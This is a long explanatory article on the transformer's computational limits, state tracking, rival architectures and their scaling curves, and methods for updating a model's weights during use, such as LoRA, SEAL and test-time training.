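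That hypothesis is false. On October 26, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and Anthropic independently found a similar one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that, for any fixed clause width, both algorithms count a formula's solutions in 2^O(v log log v/√log v) steps. The quadratic bound can still rest on the conjecture about orthogonal vectors, since a fast algorithm for the puzzle does not yield one for orthogonal vectors. That conjecture remains open, according to Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors*. The encoding above also works for clauses of unlimited width, and Brunner and colleagues write that the corresponding hypothesis for that case is open too.

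Still, there is less reason than before to trust such conjectures. In the same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams disproved another central conjecture of the field, that finding three numbers that add up to zero among n numbers takes about n² steps. Chukhin gives some evidence the other way by proving that circuits of AND and OR gates of any fixed depth need almost n² gates for orthogonal vectors. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven hypothesis, but such circuits are so weak that they can't efficiently tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

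The bound also has little bearing on short vectors. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes roughly n^(2−2/(k+1)) steps for queries and keys of d numbers, where k is d/2 rounded down. For d = 4 the exponent is 4/3, a large saving. For the 128 numbers common in real models it is 1.97, which at a million tokens would reduce the steps by a factor of about 1.5, before counting the logarithmic factors that the formula leaves out. The paper also cites a threshold found by Alman and Song for vectors of length about log n, where small entries allow nearly linear time and larger ones bring back quadratic time. The hard cases are those in which attention has to pick out a few tokens sharply, which is also what makes it useful.

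The bound also limits designs meant to replace the transformer. If the conjecture holds, a recurrent model that reads n tokens in linear time can't solve orthogonal vectors, an ability the transformer gets from attention's quadratic computation. Local and sparse attention avoid the bound only because they compute something different, and developers accept the difference when it does little harm on ordinary text.

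### How many steps fit into one pass

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit from the class TC⁰ can reproduce a single pass through a transformer, provided the number of layers is fixed and the network's numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. TC⁰ circuits are shallow, with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and may read any number of signals. Such circuits can count, add and sort.

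Tracking a series of swaps shows the probable limit of what a transformer can compute. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and each step swaps the objects in two places.

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 4 and 5 | BCAED |
| 1 and 2 | CBAED |

Doing the second swap before the first gives CABDE instead of BCADE. Because order matters, a circuit can't find the result by counting how often each swap occurs, as it could count the flips of a light switch. The direct method needs the order after swap 99 to compute the order after swap 100, and each layer can use only what earlier layers produced. At one swap per layer, a 48-layer network can handle at most 48 swaps this way.

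A shortcut is to combine the swaps. The first two amount to one rule that moves the first object to third place and shifts the next two forward. One round of computation can merge each pair of neighboring swaps into one such rule, the next can merge neighboring rules, and so on, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for a family of problems that includes this one.

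Probably no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, though, when there are five or more objects. With four or fewer, one can break any series of swaps into a few stages in which order doesn't matter and solve each stage by counting, but this is impossible with five. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses a classic result in circuit theory for its proofs, which is that following rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Circuits in NC¹ have gates with two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If a circuit of fixed depth could follow the swaps at every length, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Complexity theorists believe that it doesn't, but they haven't proved it.

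The theorem doesn't rule out a 48-layer transformer following every swap in its context, since no context holds as many as 2^48. Real models are limited mostly by the solutions that training finds. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the 60 orders of five objects that an even number of swaps can reach. In one pass, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. Doubling the depth nearly quadrupled the number of rearrangements tracked, whereas merging neighboring rearrangements would have squared it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers an explanation. Transformers learn tracking tasks fairly efficiently at one fixed length but tend to learn a separate solution for each length, while recurrent networks learn one step and repeat it.

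### Writing the steps down

A transformer that writes before it answers gets another pass for every token. In the swap task, it can write the new order after each swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap, which takes the same few layers at any length. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Li and colleagues, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve problems beyond any single pass if the number of intermediate tokens grows polynomially with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's result covers every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, because the written tokens can record each of the computer's steps. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

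He and colleagues proved a partial converse. A constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit, however they are arranged, so on tasks like this one the written chain has to grow with the input. Its content also matters. Their small models were right every time, up to 128 rearrangements, when they wrote the running result after each one. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, never beat guessing. One pass can easily combine two rearrangements, so theory doesn't explain this last failure, and it looks like another weakness of training.

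Larger models did worse than the theorem allows. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the same task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. When it could reason in writing, the 32-billion-weight version got 62% right for 4 rotations and 29% for 8. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 3%. Even with it, none got more than 7.5% beyond 8 rotations. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, removing written reasoning lowered this model's score by 82 percentage points. The drop shows how much the model relies on written reasoning, but not how well the best one-pass model could do, because a model trained to reason in writing has had no practice at answering without it.

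Writing out intermediate steps also takes computation, memory and time. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 swaps, one token each, and the model writes the new order after each swap in five tokens. Reading the prompt takes about 0.5 million comparisons in each head of a full-attention layer, and writing the 5,000 tokens takes another 17.5 million, 35 times as many. At 197 kB per token, the figure for a typical design with shared keys and values, the written tokens add about 1 GB to the cache. The model must also generate them one after another, so at 100 tokens per second the answer takes 50 seconds. Writing out the steps gets around the limit on depth by making the text longer, but the number of comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the text's length.

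### Systems that run the network many times

The proof about shallow circuits covers a fixed number of passes. A deployed system may run thousands of passes, execute programs and hand parts of a task to other copies of itself. To track a thousand swaps, it can write and run a ten-line program, using a number of tokens that barely depends on how many swaps there are. OpenAI attributes its disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis to an internal AI system. The company hasn't disclosed that system's architecture, but if it contains transformers, the limit on single passes did not stop it from removing one of the assumptions behind the other bound.

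The circuit result does apply in full to models that must answer in one pass. He and colleagues give the example of Jev, a one-pass transformer from TypeSafe AI for jobs such as classification and routing. Most of those jobs are probably shallow, in which case a written chain of reasoning would add computation without improving accuracy. A model that grades a line of reasoning in one pass has the same limit. It can check steps that follow directly from earlier ones, but not a step that omits a long calculation.

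### Keeping track without writing

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, Google DeepMind, 2026) raises the more practical objection that some things shouldn't need writing down. A reader of a novel doesn't keep restating how two characters are related. The paper argues that in a transformer, each update of such a fact ends up in a deeper layer than the one before, where the early layers that process the next words can't reach it.

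One example is a story about a man who takes the day off, packs a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first took "bank" to mean a riverside, but when asked whether he would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely. Earlier work on a 9-billion-weight model found that it arrived at the right meaning only in its deeper layers, too late for the early layers to use when processing the question. In another example, Gemini 3 had to think of a number and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower", and it gave answers that no single number could satisfy.

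Mozer and colleagues concede that newer models make the riverbank mistake much less often, which suggests that training can hide the weakness or work around it. They explain that transformers still do so well because a model that can reread everything can often look up a fact when it needs it, and can update separate facts, such as where two people are, independently. Their case is strongest where each update depends on the one before, as with the swaps.

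Several remedies keep the intermediate steps in hidden vectors. A looped transformer adds depth by running the same layers repeatedly, but Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves to higher layers with every token, so looping raises the limit without removing it. Another approach feeds the network's final vector back in as if it were a token. The model then doesn't have to put each intermediate step into words, but people can no longer read the reasoning. The argument of He and colleagues implies that this approach, too, helps with serial tasks only if the number of hidden steps grows with the input.

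A recurrent state seems the natural cure, but the cheap kinds don't provide it. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a single number at each token, and multiplying by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2. One such layer can't tell two orders of swaps apart. The complex numbers that Lahoti and colleagues introduced in Mamba-3 have the same property, so they help with odd and even counts but not with five objects. The delta rule can do better. With a new value of zero, it changes the state S to

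S − β kᵀ(kS)

With k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and β = 2, the formula swaps the first two rows of S and leaves the others alone. The usual rule can't do this because it keeps β between 0 and 1. Mozer and colleagues single out the extended version as promising because it can still train in parallel, as a transformer does.

A model that can represent the swaps may still fail to follow them reliably. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) traces the failures of recurrent models to small errors that build up until neighboring states blur together. Models whose update depends on the current state kept track over the longest series tested. Those with simpler, linear updates lost track at different lengths, which could not be predicted from what each design could express in theory.

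The strongest recent result comes from feeding a deep layer's output back at every token. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits eight layers into a part that reads tokens in parallel and a part that also takes in its own final state from the previous token. On swaps among five objects, at eight times the length used in training, this model got 97% of the final orders right, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer got under 1%. The model is slower, since each token has to wait for the one before it. When Zhang and colleagues updated the state only once every four tokens, accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. Mozer and colleagues expect the same trade-off for any model that can track arbitrary changes indefinitely, because its training can't run fully in parallel along the text. They suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence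 only in a later stage.

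## Why has no other architecture replaced it?

Some designs track swaps far better than an ordinary transformer, yet no leading developer has announced a flagship model without attention. On May 5, 2026, four researchers debated the reasons at a mock boxing match in San Francisco. Pathway, a start-up developing an alternative to the transformer, staged the event. According to Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), a "clapometer" would pick the winner by applause.

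Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper, defended the transformer. According to secondhand accounts, he argued that transformers work and that anyone who wants to replace them must show a better scaling curve. Llion Jones, another of the eight and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, argued that the field may be stuck in a local minimum. Mathias Lechner, Liquid AI's chief technology officer, wanted different designs for different hardware. Adrian Kosowski, Pathway's chief scientist, argued for models that reason in an internal state instead of in written words.

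Jones, Lechner and Kosowski co-founded companies that look for alternatives to the transformer, and Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, was one of the two moderators. Kaiser's interests were mixed too, since Pathway (2026) listed him among its investors and advisors in August. The Neuron's *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (2026) argues that the evening was less about a single winner than about the tests that will decide the question. Kaiser's test is the most exact.

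### A lower line or a steeper one

Researchers draw a scaling curve by training one design at several sizes and recording how the loss falls as training compute grows. For language models the relation is close to

L = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the compute, and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the excess loss. It forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A sets the line's height, and α sets its steepness. If two designs have equally steep lines, the better one needs less compute to reach the same loss, by the same factor at every size. If the steepness differs, that factor changes with size.

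Suppose a transformer's excess loss falls as C^(−0.10) and a rival's as C^(−0.15), but the rival needs 50 units of compute to reach the loss that the transformer reaches with 1. The rival's excess loss is then (C/50)^(−0.15), and the curves cross where

(C/50)^(−0.15) = C^(−0.10)

This gives C^0.05 = 50^0.15, or C = 50³ = 125,000. To match a transformer trained with T units, the rival needs 50·T^(2/3).

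| Transformer's compute | Excess loss | Rival's compute for the same loss | Rival's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 50 | 50× |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 5,000 | 5× |
| 125,000 | 0.309 | 125,000 | 1× |
| 125,000,000 | 0.155 | 12,500,000 | 0.1× |

A lab that tested the rival only against transformers of up to 1,000 units would find that it needed five times as much compute as the lab's own design, and would probably drop it. Reaching the crossing would also take years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 125,000-fold increase takes more than eight years.

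A small error in the slope can move the crossing a long way. If the true exponent is 0.13 instead of 0.15, the crossing moves from 125,000 units to about 23 million. Kaiser's condition is therefore harder to meet than it sounds. A rival need not be ahead yet, but its developers need enough runs of different sizes to show that its line is steeper, and a small company can't afford the largest of those runs.

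### How the transformer pulled away from the LSTM

The transformer does meet this condition against the recurrent networks that came before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Excess loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformers and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs, where C is compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating these trends to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

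Gundlach and colleagues also extended the lines to the budgets of 2023, where they estimate that all the progress they could account for since the LSTM adds up to a factor of 3,360. When they made the gap between the two slopes a quarter smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The experiment may also have put LSTMs at a disadvantage. The LSTMs had a single layer, the error signal in training reached back only 32 tokens, and modern variants such as xLSTM were left out. The researchers found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better settings may exist. The transformer's growing advantage within the tested range is good evidence, but the factors in the hundreds are guesses about budgets at which nobody has measured it.

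The same researchers also built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position signal and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so its line runs almost parallel. On this evidence, these post-2017 refinements lowered the transformer's line but hardly changed its slope, whereas the switch from the LSTM did change it.

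A successor might then look bad in the small experiments that most researchers can run. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithm may lower performance at small scale but improve it at large scale, and that limits on compute would keep people from finding out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, likewise describes many innovations as having small or even negative benefits in small training runs.

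Researchers have misjudged the transformer's own curve in this way. An influential 2020 OpenAI study implied that, as training compute C increases, model size should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Part of the mistake came from relying on small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, and they find that the error's effect first shrinks and then grows as compute increases. Even experts on the transformer drew the wrong conclusion from small runs, so small runs of a rival architecture could make it look better or worse than it would be at scale.

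### The local minimum and the tuned baseline

Jones suggests that the whole field may be in something like a local minimum, which in network training is a set of weights that every small change makes worse, although better weights exist farther away. Engineers have spent nine years adjusting training recipes, software and chips around one design. Anyone who changes the design loses the benefit of much of that work, so the new model looks worse even if the idea behind it is better.

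The value of tuning is easy to underestimate. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the settings that earlier experts had recommended for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Its loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. If the LSTM curve they fitted holds for a model this small, removing dropout lowered the loss as much as using about eight times the compute would have. That is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at the easier of the two targets.

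Years of tuning may explain part of an established design's lead, but people who propose a new method also tend to tune it harder than the one they compare it with. Muon's advantage, for example, looked much smaller once Wen and colleagues tuned the older optimizer with equal care. The gains from separate improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and multiplying the results predicted a factor of 21.7 over their LSTM baseline, but putting them all into one model gave only 7.9. A new method that halves the compute a plain transformer needs may therefore save much less in a model that already uses other modern improvements.

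The Marin team wanted a clear gain before it accepted an unfamiliar part. Reasonable decisions like this can keep people in a local minimum, and every team with one expensive run to make faces the same choice.

Still, the field is less stuck than Jones implies. Hybrids let developers replace some attention layers while keeping most of the recipe, so they can move away from the transformer in small steps, each of which has to be worthwhile on its own. Jones's argument applies best to designs that need everything to change at once.

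### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the chips and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out much of the mathematics by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks took off only in the 2010s, after people began training them on graphics processors built for video games.

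Attention consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which is what GPUs do best. An LSTM leaves much of the chip idle because it can't process all tokens at once. On Hooker's view, the transformer's success reflects how well it suits the chip, and a different chip might have favored a different design.

Kaiser replied that the early transformers also suited their chips badly. If that is so, a good idea can survive a poor match with its hardware until engineers improve the match. The reply is only partly convincing, because what matters is how well a design suits the hardware compared with its rivals. Vaswani and colleagues chose attention largely because it could use parallel processors far better than recurrence, so recurrent networks suited the hardware even worse than the early transformers did.

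Lechner draws a more modest conclusion from the same premise. A phone has little memory and usually serves one person, so a cache that grows with every token is a bigger problem there than in a data center full of processors. Liquid AI sells small models for such devices. A recurrent or hybrid design could become standard on phones without a steeper scaling curve, while transformers continue to lead in data centers.

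### Dragon Hatchling

Pathway makes a large claim for its own architecture and has published enough detail to test that claim against Kaiser's condition. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with no key-value cache. Every layer uses linear attention and carries a recurrent state, so the model is a replacement for the transformer rather than a hybrid.

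Dragon Hatchling makes its keys very long, with mostly zeros, to reduce the blurring that overlapping keys cause in linear attention. In a version with 25 million weights, each key has 32,768 numbers, none negative, and after training only about 5% of them, or about 1,640, are above zero. Two unrelated keys would share about 80 of these positions by chance, so they interfere little. Each value has 256 numbers, and each layer's state is a table of 32,768 × 256, or 8.4 million numbers. Almost all the weights are in three matrices of that size, which every layer shares.

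Kosowski and colleagues compare the 32,768 positions to neurons and the entries of the state to synapses, the connections between neurons, which strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together. The comparison motivates the design, but training uses ordinary gradient descent and graphics processors. The hardware lottery may put the design at a disadvantage on those processors. The operation counts that Kosowski and colleagues give are for a simple implementation that does not skip the empty positions, so the processor also multiplies the zeros.

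The paper's central result is that its model rivals GPT-2-style transformers with the same number of weights, from 10 million to 1 billion, when both are trained on the same data. In the translation test, the version that matched the transformer at every size had extra gates, but the code printed in the paper is for the plain version. The paper also reports that the model's loss falls faster per token of training data than a transformer's, which would matter to anyone short of data.

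The comparison plots loss against the number of weights, but Kaiser's purpose requires plotting it against compute. A GPT-2-style transformer uses each weight about once per token. Dragon Hatchling uses the same weights in every layer, so a ten-layer version uses each weight about ten times. Two models of equal size and loss could therefore differ severalfold in training compute, and a scaling curve should show that difference.

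The tested range also stops at a small scale. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and the Chinchilla rule is 20 tokens per weight, so a transformer with 1 billion weights needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Marin, with 23 billion weights active on each of 18 trillion tokens, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴, some 20,000 times as many. Over a range that wide, the relative compute needs of the two designs in the crossing example change by a factor of 27. Dragon Hatchling could gain or lose that much against the transformer between its largest published test and the scale of today's strong open models. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, so matching it doesn't show how the design compares with a transformer that has mixture of experts and a modern optimizer.

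Low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee good recall across a long document, or skill at following instructions and writing programs. There is a little outside evidence that the method trains as described. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a 25-million-weight model trained on 100 million bytes of Polish that reached a loss of 1.41 per byte. The model writes plausible sentences, but the paper includes no transformer trained on the same text for comparison.

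In August 2026 Pathway announced that early experiments confirm "Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 billion to 600 billion weights. The announcement contains no scaling curves. If they appear and hold up, they will close most of the gap in size. But if Dragon Hatchling improves with size at the same rate as the transformer, growing larger will not let it overtake the transformer. It would need a constant-factor advantage, such as giving answers more cheaply.

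Pathway's best result so far is of that kind. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-weight relative of Dragon Hatchling for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one colored grid turns into another, and the model must apply the same rule to a new grid. The examples update a memory. The model then revises a hidden workspace several times, reading the memory each time, and writes out only its final answer. It solved 118 of 400 public puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each, for $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% and, after a price cut, cost about 11 times as much.

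This supports Kosowski's claim that a model can reason without writing, at least on small grids, but it is weaker evidence about architecture. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* (2026) describes the model as specialized for such puzzles and the commercial ones as general-purpose, so a fairer comparison would be with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles. Pathway also calculated its model's cost from processor time, while some costs on the leaderboard are retail prices. The update rules and the full training recipe are secret. Researchers at Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score without seeing the weights, but they co-wrote the paper, and Kaiser, who also repeated the test, is one of Pathway's backers.

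Engdahl and colleagues measured a limit of the hidden reasoning. They showed the model how to sort two to four bars by length, then tested it with more. It was nearly always right with five bars, but got only 29 of 36 grids right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate trial with eight bars, adding an example with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. They conclude that the model partly fails to extend the rule and partly can't carry out so long a sort. The strongest general models have nearly solved this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several from November 2026 at 98.5%, possibly on a different set of puzzles.

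### Who is betting on a successor

Taken literally, Sam Altman's bet that a gain as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers still awaits is a strong claim. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that gain came from a steeper scaling line, so Altman would be betting on another change of slope, which none of the challengers here has shown. He has reasons to sound hopeful, since OpenAI needs investors to pay for very large amounts of compute, and a design whose advantage grows with scale would reward the companies that own the most compute.

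OpenAI has backed the idea by hiring Noam Shazeer. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion for a deal that licensed technology from the start-up Character.AI and brought Shazeer and part of his team back to Google, as 字母榜 reported. Less than two years later, Shazeer, who had been co-leading Google's Gemini models, left to head architecture research at OpenAI, and Altman wrote that he had waited ten years for it. The hire shows that OpenAI thinks better architectures are worth a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that they will drop attention, because Shazeer's best-known later work, on mixture of experts and on heads that share keys and values, made transformers more efficient. He now has a professional stake in finding a better architecture, but that could be an improved transformer.

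Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in early 2026 and started a company to pursue other approaches. Such a founder has to persuade investors that the established approach is nearing its limits, because otherwise they would do better to fund the labs that already use it. Pathway, valued at $500 million according to Analytics India Magazine's *Pathway Claims 11x Lower AI Reasoning Costs With 150M-Parameter Model* (2026), has the same incentive. Companies that sell transformers have the opposite one. Published curves of loss against compute, with a well-tuned transformer on the same chart, would let outsiders judge the designs without weighing anyone's motives.

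## How can a model change its weights while it is in use?

Gradient descent would work just as well on users' documents and conversations after a model's release as it did on the training data, and several research groups have tried versions of this. But the companies that sell language models keep the weights frozen, for reasons that have little to do with the attention mechanism.

### Why developers freeze the weights

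The best-known reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network had already learned. A network with only two weights can show it. Let its output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The correct output is 2 for task A, where the input is (1, 1), and 3 for task B, where the input is (1, 0). Suppose training on task A has left both weights, w₁ and w₂, at 1, which gives the right answer for task A. The developer then trains on task B alone, where the output is 1 instead of 3. Because the second input is 0, only w₁ affects the output, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The output for task B is now right, but the output for task A has gone from 2 to 4.

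The weights 3 and −1 solve both tasks exactly, but gradient descent didn't find them because the training data no longer contained task A. If the developer alternates between the tasks, correcting each in turn, the error on task A falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on, and the weights approach 3 and −1. Pretraining likewise avoids forgetting by mixing all subjects together. A deployed model would learn from whatever its users send, and the developer can't retrain it on trillions of old tokens after every conversation.

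It also matters that many users can share one copy of a model's weights, which works because a processor can multiply the same matrix by many users' vectors at once. Marin's 535 billion weights take up about 1.07 TB at 2 bytes each, which fills six of the processors that trained it. If every user had a private copy, each would need at least six processors, which would sit idle while that person read or typed.

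Developers also test a model's weights before release. Once the weights change, the test results apply to an older version, and if each user's copy changes separately, there is no longer a single model to test.

### Small add-ons

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, greatly reduces the cost of private weights. It leaves a large matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it. For an input x, the layer computes

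xW + (xA)B

If W is a 6,144 × 6,144 matrix and the add-on has rank 16, then A shrinks x from 6,144 numbers to 16, and B expands the result back to 6,144. Together A and B hold 2 × 6,144 × 16 = 196,608 numbers, about 0.5% of the 37.7 million in W. B starts as all zeros, so at first the add-on changes nothing.

So few numbers can be enough because training on a small amount of data makes a low-rank change to a matrix. If e is the error signal at the layer's output, the gradient for one token is xᵀe, a column times a row, which has rank 1. One gradient step on 16 tokens therefore changes W by a matrix of rank at most 16. Longer training can need a higher-rank change.

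The server multiplies all users' inputs by the shared W together and adds each user's (xA)B separately. An add-on for one such matrix in each of 48 layers takes 19 MB at 2 bytes per number, as much memory as the key-value cache of 96 tokens in the typical design described earlier. Training is a bigger burden than storage, since training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it.

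LoRA solves much of the sharing problem but does not prevent forgetting. A developer can always remove the add-on and get the original model back. While the add-on is active, though, it can change the output for inputs unrelated to the new lesson, and training a second lesson into the same A and B can overwrite the first.

### Models that write their own training data

Training an add-on on raw text teaches a model surprisingly little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer with 7 billion weights, questions about short passages from a reading test without showing it the passages. It got 32.7% right from what it already knew, and 33.5% after LoRA training on the passage each question was about.

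Results improved when the model first rewrote the material. Given the prompt to list several implications of a passage, it produced restatements and inferences, and training on those as well as the passage raised the score to 39.7%. The full method, called SEAL, also trains the model to write better material of this kind, which the researchers call a self-edit. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five candidate self-edits.
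2. For each candidate, the software starts from the current weights θ and trains on the self-edit, which gives new weights θ′.
3. The model with weights θ′ answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software keeps the self-edit that helped most and trains the model with weights θ to write more like it.

The last step is a simple form of reinforcement learning. It follows the gradient of the expected reward r, which is the average of r · ∇ log p(self-edit | passage). The reward is 1 for the self-edits the software keeps and 0 for the others, so only the kept ones contribute, and the step becomes ordinary next-token training on them.

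Two rounds with 50 passages each brought the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached when the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote the implications. When the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, training on the passages alone gave 32.2%, adding implications the model wrote before it was trained to write them gave 41.0%, and SEAL gave 43.8%. Adding implications therefore accounted for 8.8 points of the gain, and learning to write better ones for 2.8.

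In a second experiment, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, such as how to rotate or flip the examples and how fast to learn. It solved the puzzle in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had learned to choose these settings. These figures come from 40 attempts at eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a model of this size can solve them after the right training.

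SEAL does not prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed. Testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the method needs questions with known answers to calculate a reward. SEAL changes the model's weights but not its architecture.

### Learning from the text while reading it

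In test-time training, the network updates its weights as it reads, with the text itself as training data. If ℓ_t is the loss on token t, each token brings one step of ordinary gradient descent:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

If a story introduces a character called Ada Quill, one such step after the first mention makes "Quill" more likely after "Ada" from then on. This doesn't require attention. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* using a transformer with all its attention layers removed, so that it could see only one token at a time.

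With ordinary pretraining, the updates helped that network only slightly. Pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they stand, whereas test-time training needs weights that predict well after they have adapted. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights W₀ on the loss that remains once the updates are under way:

L(W₀) = (ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₁) + … + ℓ_T(W_{T−1}))/T

Each W_t is computed from W₀ through a series of gradient steps, so training W₀ requires computing gradients of gradients. With W₀ trained this way, the network without attention predicted 128-token texts almost as well as one with full attention.

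The practical version updates the weights about every 1,000 tokens, because one step per token is slow and unstable. Attention over the latest 8,000 tokens lets the model use text that the weights have not yet been updated on. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that never changes, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

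The largest models in the study had 3 billion weights. At that size, the model with test-time training had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens it read the text 2.7 times as fast. Hybrids based on Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the texts grew.

Results differed on a test of exact recall. When asked for a passkey hidden in a long text, the full-attention model found it at least 99% of the time at every length.

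| Length of the text in tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Keys found with the window alone | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Keys found with the window and test-time training | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |

The model seems to have found the key only when it was inside the window. The weight updates helped the model predict the text but did not preserve an arbitrary string such as the key. Tandon and colleagues expected this, because they designed the method to compress what the model reads.

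Training computes gradients of gradients, so it took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the pretraining. The researchers suggest starting from an already trained transformer instead. Each conversation also needs its own copy of the layers that change. In a model with 760 million weights, these layers hold 88 million numbers, which take up 176 MB at 2 bytes each, however long the text is. The model starts each new text from W₀.

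### Memory modules that learn

Some recurrent layers already do a small version of this. If a layer's state S should return the value v for the key k, its error can be measured as ½|kS − v|². The gradient with respect to S is kᵀ(kS − v), so one gradient step of size β is the delta rule that Gated DeltaNet uses. Whether to call S a state or a set of weights is largely a matter of taste.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, start from the same idea but store the text in a small neural network, M, in place of a single matrix. The update for token x_t is

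M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t, with S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

Here S_t is the change to the memory. The gradient is large when the memory predicts the new token's value badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term η_t S_{t−1} carries part of the previous change forward. With η = 0.5, a token that moves the memory by 1 also moves it by 0.5 at the next token and 0.25 at the one after, even if those tokens are unsurprising. The network computes η and θ from the current token, and another factor makes old content fade.

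The complete Titans design combines this memory with attention over a limited window and a few learned vectors that hold fixed knowledge about the task. The three researchers, all at Google, report that Titans beat other recurrent designs and can work with more than 2 million tokens. *Titans* came without code, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that vague descriptions of several design choices made the results hard to reproduce. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a related memory, calls the process "test time memorization" because no lasting knowledge or skill remains once the memory is cleared.

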